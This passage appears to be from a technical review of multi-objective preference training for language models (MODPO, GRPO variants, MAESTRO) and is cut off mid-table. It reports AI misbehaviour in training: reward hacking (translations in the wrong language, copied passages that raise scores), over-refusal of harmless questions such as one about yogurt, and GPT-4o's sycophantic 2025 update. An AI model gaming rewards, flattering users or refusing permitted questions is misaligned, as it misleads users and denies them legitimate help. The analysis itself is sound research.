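In the phone example, the attainable averages fill the triangle with corners at (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the front is the edge from A to C. But the guarantee doesn't much help a developer who wants a particular point on that edge. At equal weights, every mixture of A and C has the same weighted sum, and at any other weights, either A or C alone is best. Only the drift penalty makes one mixture better than the rest, so the useful range of weights in the table is very narrow.

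Real networks may not satisfy the condition. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *COS-DPO*, limit their claim that weighted sums recover the complete front to convex fronts. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, observe that the front is convex if any mixture of two available policies is also available, but they call this an idealisation for a single network. There may be no setting of the network's parameters that reproduces the mixture.

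Suppose, for instance, that a limited model makes two independent choices, each compliant with probability $p$. Two compliant choices produce A, one produces B, and none produces C. Average helpfulness is then $p^2+2p$, and average harmlessness is $(1-p)^2+2(1-p)$. Raising $p$ always improves helpfulness and worsens harmlessness, so every value of $p$ is on this model's front, including $p=0.5$, which scores 1.25 on both. But the weighted sum is convex in $p$ at every weight, so its maximum is at $p=0$ or $p=1$. Without a drift penalty, every choice of weights therefore produces one of these two extremes.

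Even where the front is convex, evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced outcomes, as in the table above. Lee and colleagues cite this result from a 1997 paper by Das and Dennis.

### Multi-objective DPO

RLHF already takes a lot of compute, and MORLHF multiplies that because each choice of weights needs its own reinforcement learning run. Zhou and colleagues derived a version of DPO for the same objective, called multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It needs preference pairs for one dimension, $k$, and reward models for the others.

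The derivation starts as DPO's does, with the closed form solved for the reward, which is now the weighted sum:

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ is the best policy for the chosen weights. The pairs record choices on dimension $k$ alone, so the Bradley-Terry model needs the gap in $r_k$. Moving the other rewards to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ isolates it:

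$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big].$$

Subtracting this expression for the rejected response from the same expression for the preferred one cancels $Z(x)$, as in ordinary DPO. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]-\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big[r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

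where $h$ is again the log-ratio of the trained and reference models' probabilities. (The subscript in $y_w$ still marks the preferred response and has nothing to do with the weights.) There are two changes from DPO. The factor $\beta/w_k$ replaces $\beta$, and the loss subtracts a reward margin, which is the weighted gap on the other dimensions divided by $w_k$. The reward margin comes from fixed reward models, unlike the DPO margin $m$, which depends on the model in training. In code the change is small. Zhou and colleagues needed two extra lines.

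The phone answers A and B show the effect of the reward margin when harmlessness is dimension $k$, with a weight of 0.1, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.9. A scores 2 points higher than B on helpfulness. If a labeller picks A as the less harmful answer, which happens 27% of the time, the reward margin is $0.9\times2/0.1=18$. Before the first update $h$ is zero, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(-18)$, or about 18, compared with 0.693 for DPO. The gradient weight, leaving out beta, is $\sigma(18)/0.1$, or about 10, which is 20 times DPO's 0.5. If the labeller picks B instead, the reward margin is −18 and the gradient weight is about 0.00000015. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards A when the labeller picks A, and has almost no effect when the labeller picks B.

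This asymmetry is correct if the data contain many labels for each pair. The pushes then cancel when the DPO margin of A over B reaches 1.7, the gap in the combined reward, $0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times2$. With one label per pair, they cannot cancel. In the 73% of cases where the label favours B, the pair barely changes the model at first, even though the combined reward clearly favours A. In the other 27%, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows past 1.7. The model then has to learn how much helpfulness matters from other pairs.

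A small $w_k$ makes the effect strong, and a weight of zero makes the formula undefined. With two preference datasets, a developer can take the labels from whichever dimension has the larger weight, which keeps the factor $1/w_k$ at 2 or less. Zhou and colleagues tried taking the labels from each dimension in turn on BeaverTails and found similar performance, although the smallest positive weight in their safety experiments was 0.2. Their question-answering experiments used weights as low as 0.1.

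### Loss weighting, soups and the MODPO experiments

A developer with pairs for both dimensions has simpler options than MODPO. One is DPO loss weighting, which trains on both datasets together and minimizes the weighted sum of their ordinary DPO losses. As the equal-weights case showed, combining losses and combining rewards lead to different policies. At a helpfulness weight of 0.6, the combined reward gap between A and C is 0.6, but weighted DPO losses give a margin of 0.37 on that pair because each labeller's choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it. At a beta of 0.1, A becomes about 39 times as likely as C under loss weighting, compared with about 403 times under the weighted reward. However far apart the two answers are, loss weighting cannot give a margin above $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41.

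With model soups, the developer trains one model per dimension and combines them afterwards, instead of training a new model for each choice of weights. According to the closed form, the developer can combine them exactly by raising each model's probability for a response to the power of its weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling. At a beta of 1, the helpfulness model gives A, B and C probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the harmlessness model gives them 4%, 11% and 84%. Combining the two at equal weights gives 38%, 23% and 38%, which is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum. A soup averages the models' parameters instead, so only one network has to run. Averaging gives the exact result only if log-probabilities, apart from rescaling, change linearly between the two sets of parameters, which isn't guaranteed.

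Zhou and colleagues compared these methods in 2023 and 2024 on models with 7 billion parameters. For safety, they used 10,000 BeaverTails examples, mostly prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They trained models at six weights from 0 to 1. In one setting, two existing reward models supplied the preference labels and later scored the results, so the "true" rewards were known. MODPO beat loss weighting and soups at betas of 0.1 and 0.5. It did at least as well as MORLHF, with somewhat better helpfulness and slightly worse harmlessness. At a beta of 0.5, its advantage over MORLHF was larger, but its models drifted a little more from the reference model.

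They suggest that learning two objectives at once from noisy data hurt loss weighting. Part of the explanation may be that loss weighting was optimizing for a different policy, as in the phone example. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

They also trained on BeaverTails' human labels, comparing only MODPO and MORLHF. GPT-4 judged harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because OpenAI's content policy ruled out using GPT-4 to judge helpful answers to dangerous questions. MODPO again had the better Pareto front of win rates against the starting model. On long-form question answering, they paired overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness, and MODPO outperformed MORLHF at similar drift from the starting model. The reward models used in training also scored these answers, so the results may reflect over-optimisation. With little weight on overall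 preference, models sometimes copied passages from the source text to avoid factual errors or omissions, which raised their scores without improving the answers.

MODPO's clearest advantage over MORLHF is that it uses less compute. Training one model for safety took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF, and training one for question answering took 9.4 and 34.0. The quality comparisons are harder to interpret because Zhou and colleagues tested models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results on a front. The plots therefore show each method's best results, but not how often a given weight produces a disappointing model.

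### Models that take the weights as input

MODPO still needs a training run for every choice of weights, whereas a weight-conditioned model needs only one because it receives the weights along with the prompt and learns to answer accordingly. During training, the developer draws new weights at each step, usually from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With two objectives, setting its concentration parameter to 1 makes all pairs of weights equally likely. A lower value makes uneven weights more likely, and a higher value makes nearly equal weights more likely.

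COS-DPO applies this to DPO loss weighting. Small networks turn the weights into a mask over eight trainable vectors, which the language model processes like extra words before the prompt. Ren and colleagues tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset with two objectives, and compared it with soups and with a separate model trained for each of 11 sets of weights. Their hypervolume metric measures how far the test losses fall below a reference point of 1.1 on both objectives, so larger is better.

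| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: seconds | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, weighted DPO losses | 0.1767 | 15,149 | 0.1687 | 94,156 |
| DPO soup | 0.1840 | 2,756 | 0.1427 | 17,139 |
| COS-DPO | 0.1942 | 1,397 | 0.1689 | 8,520 |

COS-DPO was about 11 times as fast as training separate models. On Alpaca-7B, though, the improvement in hypervolume is negligible, and the whole scale is suspect. An untrained copy of the reference model has a DPO loss of 0.693 on each objective, which already gives a hypervolume of about 0.166. The best Alpaca result is barely better than that, and the soup does worse. This does not show that training failed, because test loss can rise while a model still orders most pairs correctly, if it becomes very confident about the pairs it gets wrong. But it does make these figures weak evidence about the quality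 of the answers.

MO-ODPO, a 2025 method by Gupta and colleagues, puts the weights into the prompt as text. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the model generates two answers, reward models score them, and the one with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred response in an ordinary DPO update. Only the order of the two sums matters. In the phone example, A beats C at helpfulness weights of both 0.51 and 0.99, so the model cannot learn from comparing those two answers how a slight emphasis on helpfulness differs from an overwhelming one. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented the method on Llama-2-7B, its answers hardly varied with the weights. They attribute this to their own set-up, since Gupta and colleagues obtained a wide front with a larger model and full fine-tuning.

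*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents lambda-DPO as another steerable method. It replaces pairs of candidate answers with lists. Each dimension has a target distribution over the list, and the model learns to match a mixture of these targets with randomly drawn weights. In the published formulas, however, the model never receives the weights as input. The loss is linear in the weights, so averaging it over random draws gives the same loss as using the average weights, which are 0.25 each for four dimensions. As written, lambda-DPO is therefore equal-weight training, and changing the weights after training cannot change an answer.

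On Llama-3.2-1B, lambda-DPO averaged 46.23% across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 43.69% for DPO. But training on any one of the four dimensions alone, with the same lists, reached between 45.53% and 45.78%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on mixing dimensions and perhaps comes from the richer information in the lists. None of the six tests measures all four dimensions separately, so the results cannot show whether any dimension collapsed.

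A variant that learned which weights to sample raised the average score to 46.82%. Sun and colleagues fitted its 15-term scoring formula to five earlier results on the same benchmarks. The ten sets of weights in their worked example have similar sampling probabilities, between 8% and 11%, and average roughly 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25. Since the model does not see the weights, the sampler's main effect would be this modest shift in the average weights. A gain of 0.59 points, reported without any measure of variation between runs, is weak evidence that the sampler helps.

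### Choosing which weights to train on

A model that receives the weights as input can still learn some weightings better than others. If training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of weightings, it can neglect the rare ones. Suppose 10% of the weightings are hard to do well on. A policy that gains one point on the other 90% and loses one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.8 points, but its worst result falls by one point.

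Lee and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that moves the distribution during training. They call it MAESTRO. The prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and each round has two steps:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current Dirichlet distribution, and an update shifts the distribution towards weights that earned a low return.
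2. The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the updated distribution, and PPO trains it on the weighted reward.

The two steps play against each other, hence "adversarial" weights. Formally, training seeks

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_{\mathbf w}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathbf w}$ is the average weighted reward at weights $\mathbf w$ and $\alpha$ holds the concentration parameters. In the first step, each reward enters roughly as a rank within the batch, so that a reward with larger numbers does not decide where the distribution moves. PPO still uses the raw rewards.

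Lee and colleagues report these averages over five runs with Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. Small reward models did the scoring.

| Method | Hypervolume | Return at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 0.760 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.475 | 0.407 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.293 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.717 | 0.315 | 20.37 |
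| Rewards-in-Context | 6.603 | 0.024 | 20.12 |

Rewarded Soups averages the parameters of models that were each trained on one objective, and Bone Soups does the same with models trained on uneven mixtures of the objectives. Panacea samples the objective weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into layers added to the network. Rewards-in-Context uses supervised fine-tuning on prompts that state target scores.

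MORLHF took 101.94 GPU hours for 11 sets of weights, and MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded MORLHF's. This is surprising because a separate model for each set of weights has more freedom than one shared model and should do at least as well if both are fully trained. The MORLHF runs probably stopped short of their optimum, so the comparison reflects efficiency with limited compute more than the best either method can achieve.

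The methods in the table differ in much more than their choice of weights, so a better test of the adversary is to keep the rest of MAESTRO and sample from a fixed distribution instead. Lee and colleagues did this on HH-RLHF, an older dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Of the three fixed distributions they tried, the one with a concentration of 5 worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs, with a modest advantage on the first and a substantial one on the second. This supports the claim that no single distribution suits every task, although a developer might get most of the benefit on some tasks by trying a few fixed distributions.

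On summarisation, where one objective was brevity with clarity and the other was faithfulness to the post, the adversary made little difference. Hypervolume was 1.478 with the adversary and 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs. Return at the worst-served weights was lower with the adversary, at −0.282 against −0.184. The two reward models agreed on 44% of response pairs, close to chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, and the choice of weights matters less when the objectives conflict less.

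A low return is an unreliable sign that training has neglected a set of weights. In the phone example without a drift penalty, even a perfect policy earns only 1.5 at equal weights but 3 at either extreme. The adversary would therefore move towards equal weights even if the model had nothing left to learn there. Comparing the model's return with the best attainable return at the same weights would avoid this, but finding that best return requires training a separate model.

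MAESTRO stayed ahead on both dialogue datasets when Lee and colleagues scored the same answers with held-out reward models, which were not used in training. On HH-RLHF, however, policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The held-out reward model penalised these refusals but the training one rewarded them, and no choice of weights can correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

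### The case for and against weights

Weights turn several objectives into one, so existing training methods apply without modification. If all the weights are positive and there is no drift penalty, the ideal solution is always on the Pareto front. Weights also suit products in which users legitimately want different balances. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed some with full weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws with equal weights, and refused with full weight on harmlessness. Unlike in the phone example, equal weights here produced a sensible compromise. The steering also transferred to some extent, as a model trained on one pair of objectives responded to weights on another pair, covering four to five times the range that prompting alone achieved with the base model.

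The main objection to a weighted sum is that it sets the rate at which objectives trade off but guarantees no minimum level for any of them. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, one point of helpfulness makes up for 1.5 points of harmlessness, whether harmlessness is excellent or already dangerously low. A large enough gain in helpfulness can therefore offset any loss of harmlessness. Such a tradeoff may be acceptable for a preference such as brevity, but it usually isn't for a safety requirement.

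A developer also can't predict the outcome from the weights alone. The same weight of 0.6 gives an average harmlessness of 0.01 at a beta of 0.1 and 1.05 at a beta of 1, and the result also depends on the scale of each reward, the reference model and the prompts. To meet a minimum score, the developer has to train at several weights and check the results. Safe RLHF compares this approach with an automatically adjusted multiplier. Weight-conditioned models make the search take much less compute, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the rewards or the data change.

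Sometimes the search for weights cannot succeed. For the model that makes two independent choices, no set of weights produces the even balance $p=0.5$, but maximising helpfulness subject to a harmlessness of at least 1.25 does.

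## Why one dimension comes to dominate

A developer can weight two objectives equally and still train the model almost entirely on one of them. Besides its weight, an objective's influence depends on how much its reward or loss varies between responses, how easily the model can improve on it, how many examples the data contain for it, and whether the updates that improve it make something else worse.

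### Unequal scale and variance

Many developers now train on several rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The usual practice is to add the rewards up first. A response's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability, is then its total reward $R_j$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

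$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},\qquad R_j=\sum_i r_i(x,y_j).$$

Suppose a group contains A, B and C from the phone example, but the harmlessness reward model uses a scale ten times smaller, so its scores are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 3, 1.1 and 0.3, and the advantages are 1.11, −0.26 and −0.84. Helpfulness alone would give 1.09, −0.22 and −0.87. Harmlessness has almost no effect on the update, although both rewards have the same weight.

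Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *MO-GRPO*. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. In the phone group this gives 0.22, −0.44 and 0.22, whatever scale either reward model uses.

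The MO-GRPO experiments on translation used one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO to translate English into Japanese raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the outputs were easy-to-read English instead of Japanese. When the task was translation into Chinese, the share of outputs that weren't in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, preferred GRPO's Chinese output to the untrained model's 33.2% of the time, compared with 71.7% for MO-GRPO's.

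Unequal variance is only part of the explanation, because the readability score was also a flawed reward that favoured text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, the share of non-Chinese outputs from GRPO fell to 1.2%, and the judge preferred GRPO's translations 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. The difference in variance probably determined which reward the model exploited, but the exploitation was so damaging because that reward was flawed.

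Normalising each reward separately can amplify noise. If two responses score 0.50 and 0.51 on one reward and 0 and 3 on another, both gaps become equally large, even if the first is just noise in the reward model. Ichihara and colleagues also tried dividing the rewards by fixed standard deviations estimated in advance. This prevented the exploitation too, so the rewards seem to need a sensible scale, but not necessarily normalisation within each group. However, this method requires an extra pass over the data, and the right scale differs between kinds of text.

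### What normalising the sum erases

Even when the rewards share a scale, normalising their sum loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no rewards and two responses. The responses' advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. A response that meets both objectives is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that meets only the easier objective.

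Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then normalises the combined advantages across the whole batch. Before that last step, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice those for totals of 0 and 1. They also claim that GDPO keeps non-zero advantages for three responses with equal totals, when the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The advantages for each reward are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel when GDPO adds them.

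Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish these cases. Liu and colleagues tried this while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools correctly and in a required format. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
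| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without dividing by the standard deviation, format fell below its starting level while accuracy rose, so format collapsed by the relative definition. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but a more specific cause may be the difference in scale between the correctness reward, which ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward, which ran from 0 to 1. If all the responses in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO scales up their differences in format. Without the division, those differences stay small compared with the correctness differences in other groups. Normalising the sum can therefore preserve the effect of a small reward in some groups, even though it obscures that reward in others.

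### Unequal difficulty

An easier objective can dominate even when the rewards have equal scales. Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition mathematics with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered under both methods, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

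The length reward may dominate partly because it provides a signal more often than the correctness reward. The model can shorten its answer to any question, but if it solves a problem only 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 responses to it contain no correct answer. In those groups every response has the same correctness reward, so only length affects the update.

This also limits the effect of weights. In a group where only length varies, halving the length reward's weight halves both the differences in total reward and their standard deviation, so GRPO's advantages do not change. In the experiments, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and a clear change came only at 0.25. The cancellation cannot be the whole explanation, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising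 and its results changed just as little. If an objective is very easy to satisfy, even a small weight may be enough to satisfy it fully.

A more effective remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers. The results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
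| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

In the last row, accuracy and length are both better than before training, so answers could become much shorter without losing accuracy. The evidence that accuracy improved is weak, though, because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems and a gain of 2.3 percentage points is less than one problem on average. The remedy also requires ranking the preferences. It suits correctness and brevity, since a short wrong answer is of little use, but it is harder to apply to helpfulness and harmlessness.

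### Whether easy objectives take over in DPO

*MGDA-Decoupled* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) repeats the common claim that poorly chosen fixed weights often lead the optimiser to neglect harder objectives in favour of easier ones. Wang and colleagues likewise warn of "gradient-dominant collapse" when training averages the DPO losses of several dimensions.

DPO partly protects against this, because a pair's weight in the update shrinks as its margin $m$ grows. Leaving out the constant factor beta, the weight is $\sigma(-m)$. If every politeness pair has reached a margin of 3 while the truthfulness pairs are still at 0, a truthfulness pair has more than ten times the weight of a politeness pair (0.5 against 0.047). Training therefore shifts towards the preferences the model has not yet learned, without anyone adjusting the objectives' weights.

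The protection is incomplete because the size of an update also depends on the gradient that this weight multiplies. Suppose each objective has 100 pairs and every pair's gradient has length 1 before weighting. If all the politeness pairs require the same change in tone, their average gradient also has length 1. If each truthfulness pair involves an unrelated fact, the gradients are roughly at right angles and their average has a length of only about 0.1. The politeness update then starts about ten times as large as the truthfulness update. The sigmoid offsets this difference only when the politeness margins approach 3, which may not happen in a short training run.

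The neglected objective's pairs also gain little weight as their margins fall. Since $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1, a pair whose margin has fallen far below zero has at most twice the weight it had at the start, which is too little to offset a tenfold difference in gradient length while the other objective's margins are still small.

A training pair's weight depends on its margin, which the model can widen by memorising the pair. The training signal from that pair then disappears, even if the model does no better on new prompts. The weight can also become small while the model still favours the rejected response, because the margin is measured relative to the reference model.

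In practice, averaging the losses does not always cause a collapse. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b-it with equally weighted DPO losses on instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, using ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the best-rated answers in the dataset. The net win rate (wins minus losses) changed as follows.

| Objective | Before training | After training |
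|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Honesty | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Helpfulness | 17.7% | 19.1% |
| Truthfulness | 11.3% | 11.9% |

Scores did not fall on any of the four objectives, although none of the gains was statistically significant. This was an easy test, because the objectives probably conflict little and one pass over the data at a beta of 0.5 barely changed the model. Wang and colleagues' averaged loss lowered anti-sycophancy in Llama and raised it in Qwen. The drop in Llama is consistent with another dimension dominating, but scores alone cannot show that gradients caused the drop.

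### Uneven data

If training draws pairs at random from a pooled dataset, the number of pairs for each objective acts as a weight. Suppose 900 labels favour A over C because A is more helpful, and 100 favour C because it is less harmful. DPO's two pressures balance when

$$900\,\sigma(-m)=100\,\sigma(m),\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\ln 9\approx 2.2,$$

where $m$ is the margin of A over C. At that point each harmlessness label has a weight of 0.9 and each helpfulness label a weight of 0.1. The sigmoid has given every harmlessness label nine times the weight of a helpfulness label, and this is just enough to stop the model from moving further towards A. Starting from a reference model that makes A and C equally likely, training at a beta of 1 makes A nine times as likely as C. At a beta of 0.1, it makes A about 3.5 billion times as likely. When objectives disagree about the same responses, the sigmoid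 therefore limits domination but does not remove it.

Objectives can end up with different numbers of preference pairs even when they start with the same responses. UltraFeedback rates every response on all four objectives, but Vári-Kakas and colleagues could use a pair for an objective only if its two ratings on that objective differed, so objectives with many ties had fewer pairs. They sampled the smaller datasets more often so that every training step included a batch for each objective. This makes the counts equal, but the model sees the same few pairs repeatedly and is more likely to memorise them.

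### Labels that mix several reasons

Sometimes a single label combines several objectives, perhaps including a preference for answers that agree with the user, so there are no separate datasets to balance. Zhou and colleagues argue in their paper on contextual objectives that a model trained on such labels may learn to satisfy the average preference without learning what to do when truthfulness and safety conflict.

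Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how a small bias in the labels can grow into a large change in behaviour. They consider prompts that contain a false belief and ask how often the model agrees with it. They prove that optimisation increases agreement exactly when, among the original model's responses, agreement is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$, the factor by which the best policy multiplies each response's probability. If a proportion $p$ of the responses agree, and agreeing always adds $\delta$ to the reward, the new proportion is

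$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\delta/\beta}+1-p}.$$

Suppose labellers choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equal correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means a $\delta$ of 0.2. If the original model agrees with 30% of false claims, the best policy agrees with 34% at a beta of 1 and with 76% at a beta of 0.1. A nearly even split among labellers can therefore make an occasional fault the usual response. If the original model agreed with only 1% of false claims, the best policy at a beta of 0.1 would agree with about 7%, so a model that already resists false claims is less affected.

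Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the policy that stops agreement from rising, which amounts to a penalty on agreeing responses. In this example, a penalty of 0.2 brings agreement back to 30%. Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

It is less certain that real preference data have such a bias. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much responses agreed with users in three datasets. The last column of the table excludes ties.

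| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable response won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 55% in the worked example is therefore plausible for the overall preference. But much of that preference is harmless, because agreeing with a correct statement is usually right. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses were more agreeable by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For these invalid claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that annotators generally reward flattery.

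They also point out that a dataset with many valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general, even if every individual label is reasonable. One quality can come to dominate this way, and counting biased labels would not reveal it. The practical response is to check how often the data reward disagreement with false claims, as well as how often they reward agreement.

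Scores from automated judges can mix reasons in the same way when the grading instructions call for something like empathy or social harmony. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 such values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO. Grading instructions that emphasised a value led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The mechanism is plausible, but its effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

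### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, which a user reposted on the OpenAI forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

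OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift.

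This fits the pattern of one objective gaining at another's expense, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. OpenAI does not give the reward weights, describe the primary signal, or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. Its account supports the claims that it added a reward which can favour agreement and that the updated model was more sycophantic. The claim that the added reward caused the sycophancy by weakening the primary reward is an inference, though one made by people who could see the training data.

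It is also unclear how the primary signal lost influence. OpenAI might have given it a smaller share of the total weight, but that would not have been necessary. With GRPO, adding a second, uncorrelated reward of equal variance lowers the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71, even if the first reward's weight stays the same. OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used, so this only shows that a new reward can dilute an old one unintentionally.

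Memory may also contribute to sycophancy. OpenAI says it has seen this in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. This effect arises when the model is used and doesn't require a change in the balance of rewards.

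OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. User approval was a poor check on this update because one of its new rewards came from the same kind of approval.

### Gradient conflict

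Objectives conflict in a more direct way when the update that improves one makes another worse. Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, and the directions that most quickly improve objectives 1 and 2 are

$$g_1=(4,\,0),\qquad g_2=(-0.5,\,0.866).$$

Their lengths are 4 and 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, so they point partly against each other. Equal weights give the average, $(1.75,\,0.433)$. For a small step, the change in each objective is proportional to the inner product of the step with that objective's gradient:

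$$(1.75,\,0.433)\cdot g_1=7,\qquad (1.75,\,0.433)\cdot g_2=-0.5.$$

Objective 1 improves and objective 2 gets worse, although both have the same weight. The angle alone does not cause this, because if $g_1$ had a length of 1, the average would be $(0.25,\,0.433)$, both inner products would be 0.25, and both objectives would improve. At this angle, the average step harms objective 2 only if $g_1$ is more than twice as long as $g_2$. Differences in scale, or in how consistently an objective's pairs point the same way, therefore matter most when objectives conflict.

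Several objectives that agree can dominate the average gradient, just as one objective with a long gradient can. Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe four objectives whose gradients nearly coincide, such as several forms of helpfulness, and a fifth that opposes them, such as harmlessness. If all five gradients have length 1 and the cosine between the fifth and each of the others is −0.5, the inner product of the average with the fifth is $(4\times(-0.5)+1)/5=-0.2$. Splitting helpfulness into four objectives can therefore make harmlessness worse, even though all five objectives have the same weight.

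Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly in experiments. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B with PPO on one of the two at a time, using a separate model to score each.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
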